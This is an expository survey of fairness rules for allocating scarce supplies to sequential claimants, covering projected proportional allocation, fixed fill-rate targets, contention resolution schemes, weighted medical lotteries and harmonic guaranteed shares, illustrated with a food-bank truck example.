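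The proof uses a case in which the allocator learns too little from each arrival. Manshadi and colleagues compare it to a hurricane that damages one town after another and may turn out to sea at any point. The storm is equally likely to stop after any of the $n$ towns. Each town it hits needs $2\mu/(n+1)$ times the supply, so the expected total need is $\mu$ times the supply.

When the third town asks for help, the allocator knows that the storm has hit at least three towns, but not whether it will hit a fourth. Every decision is therefore the same whatever happens later, and the allocator's plan amounts to a list of amounts $y_1, \dots, y_n$, as fractions of the supply, that the towns will get if the storm reaches them. The amounts can't add up to more than 1, since the storm may hit every town. If it stops after town $i$, the lowest fill rate is at most that town's own, which is $y_i(n+1)/(2\mu)$.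 Averaging over the $n$ possible stopping points gives

$$\text{expected minimum} \ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n+1}{2\mu}\,(y_1+\dots+y_n)\ \le\ \frac{n+1}{2n\mu}.$$

Dividing by the benchmark $1/\mu$ gives the last line of the formula. For the other two lines, the proof adds a chance that the storm misses every town.

Suppose there are two towns, $\mu = 1.5$, and any town with a need requires the entire supply of 120 kg. The first town always has a need, and the second does half the time. If the allocator gives the first town 60 kg and keeps 60 kg, the lowest fill rate is 0.5 whether or not the second town has a need. If the first town gets all 120 kg, the lowest fill rate is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.5. Giving the first town any amount between 60 and 120 kg yields the same average.

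An allocator who knew where the storm would stop could do much better. When each town needs at least the whole supply, the best possible score with this knowledge is $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$ times the best possible score without it, where $n$ is the number of towns. This factor is 2.9 for ten towns and grows without limit as $n$ increases. No rule can therefore guarantee a fixed fraction of the score achievable with foresight, which is why Manshadi and colleagues use a benchmark based on average demand instead.

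An allocator with foresight can beat that benchmark, which is 2/3 in the running example. Such an allocator would reach a fill rate of 1 when 20 people come and 0.5 when 80 come, an average of 0.75. Ma, MacRury and Stein (2025), in *Forward-backward Contention Resolution Schemes for Fair Rationing*, point out that even the best rule without foresight may score above the benchmark. So a rule guaranteed to reach 75 percent of the benchmark isn't necessarily within 25 percent of the best rule.

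### Projected proportional allocation

A simple rule reaches the limit exactly. If the allocator knew everyone's demand, the best plan would be to give everyone the same fill rate, equal to the supply divided by total demand (or 1 if there is enough for all). Projected proportional allocation does the same calculation at every arrival, using the average of later demand because the actual figure is unknown:

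$$\text{fill rate}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{remaining supply}}{\text{current demand}+\text{expected later demand}}\right).$$

After each arrival, the allocator updates the expected later demand using all the demands so far. If a severe outbreak in one state usually means a severe outbreak in the next, a high demand from the first state raises the forecast for the second, which lowers the first state's fill rate. This is one of the re-solving rules that Sinclair and colleagues tested, with needs in place of head counts. The allocator needs to know only average demand, not its full distribution, and never runs out while more demand is possible.

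The rule does so well because the ratio of expected remaining need to remaining supply starts with an average of $\mu$ and has no tendency to rise. Expected remaining need is the current claimant's need plus the average for everyone later. The fill rate is 1 divided by the ratio, or 1 if the ratio is below 1. When the allocator rations the current claimant at this rate, need and supply shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same for everyone still to come. If the allocator meets the claimant's need in full, with supply to spare, the ratio falls. Only news about demand can raise it, and good and bad news cancel out on average.

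The lowest fill rate of the whole sequence depends on the highest value the ratio reaches. A gambler in a fair game has at most an even chance of ever doubling the stake and at most a one-in-ten chance of multiplying it by ten. The ratio likewise has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $10\mu$. When $\mu$ is at least 1, the worst pattern consistent with these odds makes the lowest fill rate equally likely to be any fraction of the benchmark between 0 and 1, so its average is half the benchmark, which is the limit for a very long sequence.

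Shorter sequences offer fewer occasions for bad news, so the guarantee is higher. Manshadi and colleagues find the exact figure by working backwards from the last claimant. Suppose that $k$ claimants are still to come, their expected need is $m$, the remaining supply is $s$, and the lowest fill rate so far is $f$ (or $(n+1)/(n\mu)$, if that is smaller). They prove that the final minimum will average at least

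$$f\left(1-\frac{k}{2(k+1)}\cdot\frac{m f}{s}\right).$$

If there is enough supply at an arrival to give everyone expected a fill rate of $f$, then $f$ does not change. Otherwise $f$ falls to the current claimant's fill rate. The bound holds in both cases. At the start, $k=n$ and $m/s=\mu$, so the expression gives the formula for the limit.

The same rule also has the best possible ex-ante guarantee, which concerns the claimant with the lowest average fill rate. As a fraction of the benchmark, the guarantee is $1-\mu/4$ when $\mu$ is below 1, $\mu(1-\mu/4)$ when $\mu$ is between 1 and 2, and 1 when $\mu$ is above 2. It doesn't depend on the number of claimants, because the expected ratio of need to supply is at most $\mu$ at every place in the sequence.

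Manshadi and colleagues also considered a stricter version, in which nobody gets a higher fill rate than the lowest so far. Its ex-post score is at least as good, and its ex-post guarantee is the same. But the last claimant with any need would always have the lowest fill rate, which systematically disadvantages late arrivals, so they prefer the original.

### Fixing the fill rate in advance

An allocator might instead announce a target, such as 60 percent of everyone's need, and keep to it until the supply runs out. This rule is easy to explain, and the federal government's first formula for medical supplies in spring 2020 worked roughly this way.

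If the allocator chooses the best target for the distribution of demand, this rule has an ex-post guarantee of

$$\frac{\max(1,\mu)}{\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+1}},$$

whatever the number of claimants. The guarantee is 0.41 when expected need equals supply, compared with 0.60 for projected proportional allocation with four claimants, and it approaches 0.5 as scarcity increases.

The weakness is that the supply may run out before the last claimant arrives, leaving that person with nothing. A lower target makes this less likely but gives everyone less. In the worst case, all the targets worth considering perform equally badly, because the added risk of running out cancels the gain from a higher target. Manshadi and colleagues found this case by treating the problem as monopoly pricing. The target corresponds to the price, the chance that the supply lasts corresponds to the chance of a sale, and the score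 is at least the expected revenue.

A fixed target also ignores information that arrives along the way. In one of their examples, the first of three claimants needs a tiny amount, and the exact amount reveals whether the third will need the whole supply or nothing. The second always needs the whole supply. Projected proportional allocation gives the second claimant half the supply if the third will need it and all of it otherwise, for an expected minimum of 0.75. A fixed target achieves at most 0.5.

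Fixing amounts instead of fill rates is even worse. When expected need is at least as large as supply, the best such plan guarantees only $1/n$ of the benchmark for $n$ claimants, or a tenth for ten. In the worst case, one claimant chosen at random has all the need, and the shares fixed for the other nine cannot help that claimant.

But a fixed target can do better than projected proportional allocation when the allocator can predict total need accurately. Manshadi and colleagues prove a guarantee for the fixed target that improves as the coefficient of variation of total need falls. When expected need equals supply, the guarantee is about 0.50 for a coefficient of 0.3, 0.69 for 0.1 and 0.79 for 0.05. Projected proportional allocation can guarantee only 0.5 for a long sequence if nothing limits the distribution of need.

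The 100-stop food bank route from the previous section shows where the difference comes from. About 250 people come, give or take 12, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.05. Suppose each person needs one unit and the truck carries 250. If the allocator gives everyone 0.9 units, the truck runs short on about one trip in a hundred. Under projected proportional allocation, the truck reaches the last stop with roughly enough for an average crowd of 2.5 people, so if four people are waiting, each gets about 0.6 units. The fixed target avoids this because the allocator keeps a margin until the end, but about 25 units are left over on an average trip.

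### A simulated epidemic

Manshadi and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated epidemic, using a standard model in which people go from susceptible to exposed, then infectious, then recovered. The model had four locations in a line with 1,000 people each, and 1.5 percent of each location's contacts were with its neighbours. The infection started at one end and spread along the line, and the contact rate varied randomly over time. They measured each location's need for supplies by its peak number of infections.

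They ran the model 1,000 times and set the supply equal to the average total need, the level at which the theoretical guarantee is lowest. Total need varied a great deal, with a coefficient of variation of 0.66. The locations' needs were strongly correlated and peaked about three weeks apart.

For the projected rule, the researchers estimated expected later demand from the ten simulated epidemics most similar to the current one up to that point. They also approximated the best possible rule with dynamic programming, using a million simulated epidemics. The waste in the table is supply that somebody could still have used.

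| Rule | Expected minimum fill rate | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0.831 | 0 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.785 | 1.1% of supply |
| Projected proportional allocation | 0.782 | 0.7% of supply |
| Best fixed target | 0.544 | 0 |

Projected proportional allocation scored well above its guarantee of 0.60 and almost as high as dynamic programming. It also held up well with a badly calibrated epidemic model. It did better than the best fixed target, which in this setting was 100 percent. That target amounts to first come, first served, because it means serving every location in full until nothing is left.

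The locations' needs were so closely linked that the allocator could learn a lot about the later ones from the first, which suits a rule that updates its forecast. A pantry truck whose crowds are independent gets no such advantage, so the results probably apply better to epidemics than to food banks. The four locations were also the same size and always peaked in the same order.

### The truck with 120 kg

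In the running example, projected proportional allocation gives the same amounts as the re-solving rule in the previous section. Each person at the first stop gets 1.33 kg, a fill rate of 2/3. This is the lowest fill rate if 20 people come to the second stop. If 80 come, the lowest is 0.42, at the second stop. The expected minimum fill rate is 0.54.

The allocator can get a higher score by serving the first stop in full.

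| First stop's fill rate | Second stop's, if 20 come | Second stop's, if 80 come | Expected minimum | Waste if 20 come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1 kg each) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 kg |
| 0.67 (1.33 kg each) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 26.7 kg |
| 1 (2 kg each) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |

The score is based only on the worst-served person on each day and is then averaged over days, so a very good day can offset a very bad one. This is why a score designed to protect the worst-served is highest when the second crowd risks getting a quarter of what it needs. An allocator who also wanted to protect people against the worst day would give 1 kg at the first stop, so that nobody's fill rate could fall below 0.5.

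The sizes of the crowds matter too. Raising the first stop's fill rate by 0.1 takes 8 kg. If 20 people come next, the lowest fill rate rises by 0.1. If 80 come, they need 160 kg, so losing 8 kg lowers the lowest fill rate by only 0.05. With equal odds, the allocator raises the score by giving more to the people already there. More generally, giving more raises the score whenever the chance of a small crowd is more than half the chance of a large one. So if the chance of a large crowd rises from just under two-thirds to just over, the amount with the highest score falls from 2 kg per person to 1 kg.

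Manshadi and colleagues give a similar example with two claimants. Scaled to a 120 kg supply, the first claimant needs about 160 kg, and the second is equally likely to need 160 kg or nothing. If the first needs slightly more than 160 kg, the plan with the highest expected minimum gives that claimant about 60 kg. If the first needs slightly less, the best plan gives that claimant all 120 kg and leaves nothing for the second. The expected minimum is about 0.375 in both cases. Projected proportional allocation gives the first claimant about 80 kg either way, and its expected minimum is almost the same.

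They use the example to argue against choosing the rule with the highest score. An official would struggle to explain why a tiny change in one claimant's need had doubled that claimant's allocation. The projected rule's lowest average fill rate is also higher here, at 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the highest-scoring plan when the first claimant needs slightly more than 160 kg. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't follow from the aim of maximizing the expected minimum. On the truck, someone who cared only about that aim would recommend giving 2 kg at the first stop.

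### What the lowest share leaves out

The main objection is that a single number leaves out too much. Suppose the truck has given 1.33 kg to each person at the first stop, and 20 people come to the second. The allocator could give them 2 kg each or only 1.33 kg each. The lowest fill rate is 2/3 either way, so the score gives no reason to choose the larger amount, even though the smaller one wastes another 13.3 kg. The score also doesn't penalize the 0.67 kg gap between the stops if people at the second get the full 2 kg they can use.

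The levelling-down objection is a good defence of the gap that comes from giving the last crowd more, since doing so takes nothing from anyone. The gap left by a large second crowd is harder to defend, because people at the first stop then have food that could have raised the lowest fill rate. The score counts this, but as the table shows, the plan with the widest gap can still score best.

Gao and colleagues found that a better score on measures of the worst-served didn't necessarily mean a smaller difference between the highest and lowest fill rates. When they chose the amounts and the order of the stops together, the scores rose only slightly, but the differences shrank substantially, mainly because of the better order.

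The reply to the objection about waste is weaker. Projected proportional allocation gives the last claimant as much of the remaining supply as they can use, and it wasted under 1 percent of the supply in the epidemic simulation. But in the running example it leaves 26.7 kg on the truck half the time, so on average 11 percent of the load goes unused. Manshadi and colleagues plan to study unused supply.

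The same problem can arise earlier in the sequence. Suppose the first claimant ends up with a fill rate of 0.3. The allocator can't later raise the minimum above 0.3, so the score is the same whether everyone else gets 0.3 or everything they need. One possible fix is to make the lowest fill rate as high as it can be, then raise the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on. Economists call this leximin.

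Another option is to use an average of everyone's fill rates that gives extra weight to low ones. Manshadi and colleagues consider a range of such averages, from the plain share of total need met to the lowest fill rate. Their rule keeps its guarantee for all of them, since an average can't be lower than its lowest number, but they don't show that this guarantee is still the best possible.

Other researchers add waste to the objective directly. Ma, Wang and Zheng (2023), in *On fairness and efficiency in nonprofit operations*, combine the largest shortfall in any community on each occasion, averaged over all possible occasions, with the expected amount left over. They find that the best rule has two thresholds. For food banks that use several trucks, Balcik, Iravani and Smilowitz (2014), in *Multi-vehicle sequential resource allocation for a nonprofit distribution system*, plan the routes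 mainly for fairness and consider waste only implicitly. An allocator who adopts a combined objective has to decide how much unfairness to accept for each kilo of food saved, a decision that the expected minimum fill rate seemed to make unnecessary.

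## The case for equal expected service

A score based only on the worst-served person stops being useful when the supply comes in whole units. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, and one patient will need it today and another tomorrow. Under any policy, at least one patient gets nothing, so the lowest fill rate is zero. Giving the ventilator to the first patient therefore scores the same as tossing a coin for it, although the coin gives both patients an even chance.

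Some researchers therefore judge a rule ex ante, by the service each person or group can expect. In their view, arriving late shouldn't lower that expectation. They add that many allocators do the same job every day, so a group that does badly on Monday can do better later in the week.

Averbakh and colleagues make both arguments. Over many days, a group receives close to the amount it could expect. A group with a 50% chance of a unit each day will get one on about 183 days of the year, give or take 10.

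### The criterion and the load

In the model, an allocator has $K$ whole units to distribute over a day of $T$ time slots. At most one request arrives in each slot, for no more than $K$ units, and the allocator may fill any part of it. The allocator knows the probability of every possible request in every slot, and requests are independent across slots. Each group $i$ has a priority weight $\beta_i$, which is 1 for the most urgent group and lower for the others.

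If $A_i$ is what group $i$ receives over the day and $D_i$ is what it asks for, a rule achieves level $\alpha$ when every group has

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i]\ \ge\ \alpha\,\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[D_i].$$

Suppose two groups with weights 1 and 0.5 each ask for 10 boxes a day on average. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the first must receive at least 4 boxes a day on average and the second at least 2. Averbakh and colleagues prefer this test to the expected fill rate that Manshadi and colleagues use, because a group with no demand on most days can have a high expected fill rate even if the allocator never serves it.

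The load, $R$, is expected demand divided by supply, with each group's demand multiplied by its weight:

$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[D_i].$$

With 10 boxes for the two groups above, $R = (10 + 5)/10 = 1.5$. If all the weights are 1, the load equals the supply scarcity $\mu$. No rule can achieve a level above $1/R$, since that would take more than the whole supply.

### When arrivals change during the day

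If the probabilities can change from slot to slot, the best level that an allocator can guarantee is $1/(1+R)$.

The worst case has a very unlikely request at the end of the day. Suppose every request is for the entire supply, and almost all the expected demand $R$ comes before the last slot. To give the earlier groups their share, the allocator must hand out a fraction $\alpha R$ of the supply on average, which leaves $1 - \alpha R$. A top-priority claimant may appear in the last slot, with a probability so small that it adds almost nothing to $R$. The allocator must still be able to offer this claimant a fraction $\alpha$ on average, so $\alpha \le 1 - \alpha R$, which gives $\alpha \le 1/(1+R)$.

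Averbakh and colleagues reach this limit with a rule that sometimes refuses a request on purpose. Before the day begins, the allocator works out $\gamma_{tj}$, the fraction of a request for $j$ units in slot $t$ that the remaining supply will cover on average. When such a request arrives, the allocator fills as much of it as possible with probability

$$\frac{1}{(1+R)\,\gamma_{tj}}$$

and otherwise gives nothing. On average, then, every claimant receives $1/(1+R)$ of what they asked for, whatever the slot. The formula never gives a probability above 1. The allocator hands out at most $R/(1+R)$ of the supply on average, so at least $1/(1+R)$ remains, and $\gamma_{tj}$ can't fall below that. For a group with a weight below 1, the allocator first makes a separate draw and considers the request only with probability $\beta_i$.

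Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for the next three days, and each day there is a one-in-three chance that a patient will arrive who needs it for the rest of the period. Expected demand equals supply, so $R = 1$ and each patient should have a one-in-two chance of getting it.

| Day | Chance the ventilator is free | Chance of accepting a patient if it is | Patient's chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
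| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Giving patients equal chances leaves the ventilator unused half the time, although there is only a 30 percent chance that no patient comes. About one time in five, then, the hospital turns a patient away and nobody uses the machine. A doctor seems unlikely to follow the rule on the first day.

### When arrivals are steady

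The allocator can guarantee more if the probabilities are the same in every slot. The best level is then

$$\frac{1-(1-R/T)^T}{R},$$

which is always at least $(1-e^{-R})/R$ and is very close to it when there are many slots.

| Load $R$ | Arrivals that vary | Steady arrivals, many slots | Upper limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
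| 3 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Averbakh and colleagues achieve this with a rule they call Random Cyclic Blocks. Suppose 10 boxes of food are numbered around a circle. When a claimant asks for 4 boxes, the allocator draws a random starting number, say 8, and hands over boxes 8, 9, 10 and 1, except any already given away. If boxes 9 and 10 are gone, the claimant gets only boxes 8 and 1, even if other boxes remain.

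The random start gives every box the same chance of falling within a claimant's block. In any slot, the chance that somebody claims a particular box is $R/T$, and the box goes to the first person who claims it. The probability that someone has claimed it by the end of the day is $1-(1-R/T)^T$. Because the groups' probabilities never change, each group's chance of being the first claimant is proportional to its weighted demand. Dividing the expected number of boxes handed out by the weighted demand gives the formula. No rule can guarantee more, because if every request is for the whole supply, the allocator cannot hand out anything on a day when no request comes.

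This guarantee protects groups, but how much a person receives still depends on when they arrive. At $R = 1$ with many slots, the first claimant of the day gets everything they ask for, while someone who comes in the last slot can expect only 37 percent. The groups do equally well because each is as likely to come early as late. If people in one group tend to come after work, this assumption fails, and the allocator has to go back to the rule for varying arrivals, which has a lower guarantee.

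### Filling part of a request

Many allocators either fill a request completely or refuse it. Averbakh and colleagues prove that no such rule can match their guarantees for partial filling. Suppose there are 10 boxes and ten groups, each certain to ask for 6. After one group gets its 6 boxes, the remaining 4 can't fill another request. The allocator can do no better than pick one group at random, which gives each group a tenth of its demand on average. If the allocator may fill part of a request, the guarantee is 1/7 of each group's demand, and giving each group one box achieves 1/6.

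The same happens with steady arrivals. If two requests for 6 boxes each are certain to come, an all-or-nothing allocator meets half the total demand, while Random Cyclic Blocks meets 70 percent on average.

Partly filling a request helps only if the claimant can use what they receive, though. Four boxes of food are useful to someone who wanted six, but half a course of a drug may not be.

### Contention resolution

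Refusing some requests to save supply for later ones is an older idea, which computer scientists call contention resolution. Suppose several people might ask for a single unit, and person $i$ asks with known probability $x_i$. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so one unit is enough on average, but sometimes two or more people ask. A contention resolution scheme decides whose request to accept, so that everyone who asks has at least a fixed chance $c$ of getting the unit.

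Serving whoever comes first doesn't give claimants equal expected service. If the first claimant asks with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01, the second will find the unit gone 99 times out of 100. If the allocator instead accepts the first claimant's request half the time, the unit is still free for the second claimant 50.5 percent of the time. Accepting the second claimant's request 99 percent of the time when the unit is free then gives that claimant a 50 percent chance too.

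An allocator can always achieve $c = 1/2$ in this way. If everyone who asks has a one-in-two chance of getting the unit, the probability that it has gone before a given claimant arrives is at most half the sum of the probabilities that earlier claimants ask, and so at most 1/2. The example also shows why no scheme can promise more than 1/2 in every case, by the same argument as for Averbakh and colleagues' limit at $R = 1$.

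*Online Contention Resolution Schemes* (Feldman, Svensson and Zenklusen, 2015) introduced this version of the problem, in which requests arrive one at a time in an order the allocator can't choose. When the order is random, the best possible $c$ rises to $1 - 1/e$, or 0.632. Dughmi, Livanos and Nuti (2026) point out in *Optimal Contention Resolution from Samples* that even an allocator who saw all the requests at once couldn't guarantee more. If many unlikely requests add up to one expected request, there is only a 63 percent chance that any of them arrives.

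The guarantee improves quickly with the number of units. With $k$ units, expected demand of $k$ and arrivals in random order, it is $1 - e^{-k}k^k/k!$, which is 0.87 for 10 units and 0.96 for 100. An allocator with one ventilator has to sacrifice far more to give people equal chances than an allocator with a hundred.

The allocator also needs to know the probabilities, though rough knowledge can be enough. For one unit and a fixed order, Dughmi and colleagues prove that two past observations of whether each claimant asked are enough to guarantee 1/2, and one is enough for 0.48.

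### Driving the route backwards

In their 2025 work on fair rationing, Ma and colleagues apply these schemes to divisible supplies. The allocator sets a cap for each stop in advance, and the stop gets the smallest of its demand, its cap and what is left on the truck. If the aim is a high expected fill rate, the allocator may also refuse very large demands, which use a lot of supply for each point of fill rate. The allocator chooses each cap so that the stop's expected allocation equals its chance of being served under a contention resolution scheme. Such a cap always exists because the worst case for a stop is a truck that arrives either full or empty, as in the one-unit problem.

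For any fixed route with independent demands, the rule gives each stop at least half the highest expected level of service that an allocator who knew every demand in advance could give to every stop. This holds whether service means the ratio of expected allocation to expected demand or the expected fill rate.

A random order of stops would raise the guarantee to 0.632 but would make the truck drive farther. Ma and colleagues point out that reversing the route on half the days adds no distance, and they prove that it raises the guarantee to $1/(1+e^{-1/2})$, or 0.622. With many small stops, the first stop of the day has a 0.87 chance of being served and the last has a 0.38 chance, but every stop's chance averages 0.622 over the two directions.

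The guarantees are lower when a claimant can use only a complete order, such as a factory that can't start production without all its parts. Ma and colleagues can guarantee these claimants 1/3 with a reversible route and 0.319 with a route in one direction.

### The truck with 120 kg

In the running example, the two ways of measuring expected service give different answers. Let $f$ be the fill rate at the first stop, which receives $80f$ kg. If 20 people come to the second stop, they take the 40 kg they can use. If 80 come, they take the remaining $120 - 80f$ kg.

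The second stop therefore receives $80 - 40f$ kg on average, out of an expected demand of 100 kg. Setting this ratio equal to the first stop's, $f$, gives $f = 0.8 - 0.4f$, so $f = 0.571$, or 1.14 kg each.

The second stop's fill rate is 1 if 20 people come and $0.75 - 0.5f$ if 80 do, which averages $0.875 - 0.25f$. Setting this equal to $f$ gives 0.7, or 1.4 kg each. (Projected proportional allocation, with 1.33 kg, falls in between.)

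| What the allocator makes equal | First stop | Second stop, if 20 come | Second stop, if 80 come | Waste if 20 come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected allocation ÷ expected demand | 1.14 kg | 2 kg | 0.93 kg | 34.3 kg |
| Expected fill rate | 1.4 kg | 2 kg | 0.8 kg | 24 kg |

The answers differ because the expected fill rate counts each day equally, while the ratio counts each person equally. Over one quiet day and one busy day, 100 people come to the second stop, 80 of them on the busy day. If each person at the first stop gets 1.4 kg, these 100 people average only 1.04 kg. If each gets 1.14 kg, the 100 people at the second stop also average 1.14 kg. The ratio seems the better measure if the aim is that no one should lose out by living near the end of the route.

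An allocator who knew the size of the second crowd could raise the equal ratio from 0.571 to 0.667 and the equal fill rate from 0.7 to 0.75. In this example, the allocator loses much less by not knowing than the guarantee of one half allows.

Reversing the route on half the days raises the equal ratio to 0.643. Although this plan is equal on average, few people would call it fair. The stop with 40 people gets 1.57 kg each on forward days. On backward days it gets 2 kg each if the truck has met only 20 people, and nothing if it has met 80, which happens on a quarter of all days. This plan is best because on forward days, some of the extra food given to the 40 would go to waste if it were held back and only 20 people came next. On a backward day with a large crowd, every kilo for the 40 comes from the other 80.

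### Turned away today

A high average over time doesn't help a person who gets nothing today. Hospitals faced this problem in 2020, when the antiviral drug remdesivir was scarce. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) recommends a lottery in which a patient's basic chance is the number of courses available divided by the number of patients expected. With 25 courses for 100 expected patients, the basic chance is 25 percent whether a patient arrives on the first day or the last. That chance is multiplied by 1.25 for essential workers and for people from disadvantaged areas, and halved for patients likely to die of another condition within a year.

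The policy doesn't adjust the basic chance for these weights. If 40 of the 100 patients had a raised chance and nobody had a lowered one, 27.5 patients would win on average, but there are only 25 courses. Averbakh and colleagues avoid this by including the weights in the load.

Staff draw one number for each patient. According to *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (McCreary, 2024), the Pittsburgh hospitals told doctors that a patient who lost could not enter again the next day because the drug was so scarce. A fair average over the month therefore did not help a patient who lost.

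Ma and colleagues accept that expected service is a poor fit for such cases. They think the outcome for the worst-served is a reasonable standard for one-time allocations, such as ventilators in the pandemic, and that expected service suits weekly deliveries, where an allocator can make up for a small delivery in another week. This weakens the case for expected service, because its two main arguments apply best to different goods. Ventilators and courses of drugs come in whole units, but a patient usually needs them once. People come back for food every month, but an allocator can divide it, so there is less need for a lottery.

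For ventilators and drugs, the best reply is that every rule leaves someone with nothing, and the alternative to equal chances is often first come, first served. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) note in *Lottery or Triage?* that a widely cited 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended random selection over first come, first served for patients with similar prognoses. The public may not agree. When Thomas and colleagues asked 15,380 people in 14 countries how to allocate vaccines for 500 of a clinic's 1,000 nurses, average approval was 37 out of 100 for a lottery and 61 for a committee of doctors that would pick the nurses who stood to benefit most. Respondents weren't asked to rate a queue, so the survey doesn't show that people prefer queues to lotteries.

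Repeating a lottery can also help the same individuals if the allocator tracks who has already won. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a Pittsburgh lottery for a preventive drug, with 450 doses for 10,834 patients with very weak immune systems. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries each and made up 29 percent of the winners, compared with 17 percent in a simulated lottery with equal chances. The hospitals repeated the lottery with each new shipment, about every two weeks, removing patients who had already received the drug. Within about two months, everyone in the group had received an offer.

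An allocator who equalizes the chance of an offer may still leave expected service quite unequal, because some groups may be less likely to receive what they are offered. Only 125 of the first 450 winners received the drug, while 181 declined it and 86 didn't answer repeated calls. Among the winners, 118 of 402 White patients received it, but only 3 of 41 Black patients did.

The criterion used by Averbakh and colleagues doesn't require the allocator to track who missed out before. If someone visits a pantry once a month and has an even chance of a box each time, independent of earlier visits, they have a 7 percent chance of getting three boxes or fewer in a year. Giving priority to people who got no box on their last visit would make this much less likely.

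## The case for guaranteed shares without a forecast

Most of the rules so far need a forecast, such as the average demand still to come or the probability of every request. Other researchers think the allocator should guarantee each person something regardless of who arrives later.

A forecast may not exist, as at the start of an epidemic of a new disease. It may also be badly wrong, as a forecast based on past visits to the Southern Tier's pantries would have been when the pandemic began. Even a good forecast invites argument, because it affects who gets how much. A state that receives few ventilators because an agency expects a worse outbreak next door has reason to dispute the agency's model. A promise of, say, a fifth of the hindsight fair share is harder to dispute, because anyone can check it afterwards by counting the claimants. Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge also write in *Online Fair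 Division under an Oblivious Adversary* that assuming no distribution is valuable when arrivals change over time or are poorly understood.

Researchers work out how much an allocator can promise by imagining an opponent who knows the allocation rule and picks the arrivals that make the rule do worst. A promise that holds against this opponent holds for any arrivals.

### One good and an unknown number of people

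Suppose people arrive one at a time to share a supply $B$ of one divisible good, and the allocator knows only that at most $N$ will come. The allocator promises everyone at least a fraction $c$ of the hindsight fair share.

When the $k$-th person arrives, the allocator can't rule out that this person is the last. If so, the hindsight fair share is $B/k$, so the $k$-th person must get at least $cB/k$ on the spot. This is true of every arrival up to the $N$-th, and the total can't exceed the supply, so

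$$cB\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right)\le B, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad c\le\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N}.$$

The allocator can reach this limit by giving the $k$-th person exactly $cB/k$. The supply lasts for $N$ people, and each new arrival lowers the hindsight fair share but not what earlier people have, so their guarantee still holds. Randomizing the amounts doesn't raise the limit, because the expected amounts would have to satisfy the same inequality.

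The sum in brackets is the $N$-th harmonic number, $H_N$. Vardi, Psomas and Friedman (2022) give this rule for shared computer memory in *Dynamic Fair Resource Division*. Their results imply that no rule can do better unless the system can take memory back, as most of the systems they study can.

With $N = 100$, the sum is 5.19 and $c$ is 0.193. The first person gets 19.3 percent of the supply, the second gets half that, and the hundredth gets 0.19 percent.

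| People who come | Hindsight fair share | Last person gets | People who get less than the fair share | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of supply | 19.3% | 1 | 80.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% | 9 | 43.5% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.39% | 41 | 13.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.19% | 81 | 0 |

If only 10 people come, the harmonic rule gives nine of them less than a tenth of the supply each and leaves more than two-fifths of it unused. The allocator could instead give everyone 1 percent, which treats people equally and is exactly right if 100 come. But if 10 come, each gets only a tenth of the hindsight fair share, and 90 percent of the supply is left over. The harmonic rule keeps everyone above 19 percent of the fair share in every case, but it gives the first person a hundred times as much as the hundredth, which Sinclair and colleagues would be unlikely to call fair.

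The guaranteed fraction shrinks as $N$ grows. An allocator can guarantee half the hindsight fair share to at most 3 people, a quarter to at most 30, and a tenth to at most 12,366. No fixed fraction can be guaranteed without a limit on $N$, because the harmonic sum grows without bound. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Without a limit, an allocator can still give everyone something. For example, it can give the $k$-th person $1/(k(k+1))$ of the supply without ever running out, but that person gets only $1/(k+1)$ of the fair share if nobody else comes. Other rules make this fraction fall more slowly, but it always falls towards zero.

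The guarantee therefore requires one piece of outside knowledge, the largest number of people who could come, $N$. Overestimating $N$ does much less harm than underestimating it. Raising $N$ from 100 to 1,000 lowers the guarantee only from 19 to 13 percent, but if $N$ is too low, the allocator has nothing left for person $N+1$.

In the running example, the most the allocator can guarantee everyone is 1 kg. This matches Guarded-Hope's lower amount, but here the figure doesn't depend on the odds of a large crowd.

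Promising a fraction of the hindsight fair share leads to a different allocation. Suppose each person at the first stop gets $x$ kg. If 20 people come next, the hindsight fair share is 2 kg, so the first 40 people get a fraction $x/2$ of it. If 80 come, the fair share is 1 kg, and each person at the second stop gets $1.5 - 0.5x$ kg. The two fractions are equal at $x = 1.5$, which guarantees everyone at least three-quarters of the hindsight fair share. People at the second stop then get 0.75 kg each if 80 come. If 20 come, they get 2 kg each and 20 kg is left over, compared with 40 kg when people at the first stop get 1 kg each. The allocator therefore has to choose between promising an amount and promising a fraction, and someone who needs a minimum amount to get through the week would probably prefer the guaranteed 1 kg.

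### People who want different things

An allocator may know exactly how many people will come but not what they will want. In *Online cake cutting*, Walsh (2011) considers sharing a cake at an office party where some people arrive late and others leave early. "Cake" stands for anything divisible whose parts people value differently, such as time on a telescope.

Walsh proves that no procedure can guarantee everyone at least an equal share of the total value, as each person judges it. Someone must leave with a piece before the last person arrives, and that piece may be the only one the last person values. The same argument rules out envy-freeness, and a similar one rules out guaranteeing that everyone values their own piece equally highly.

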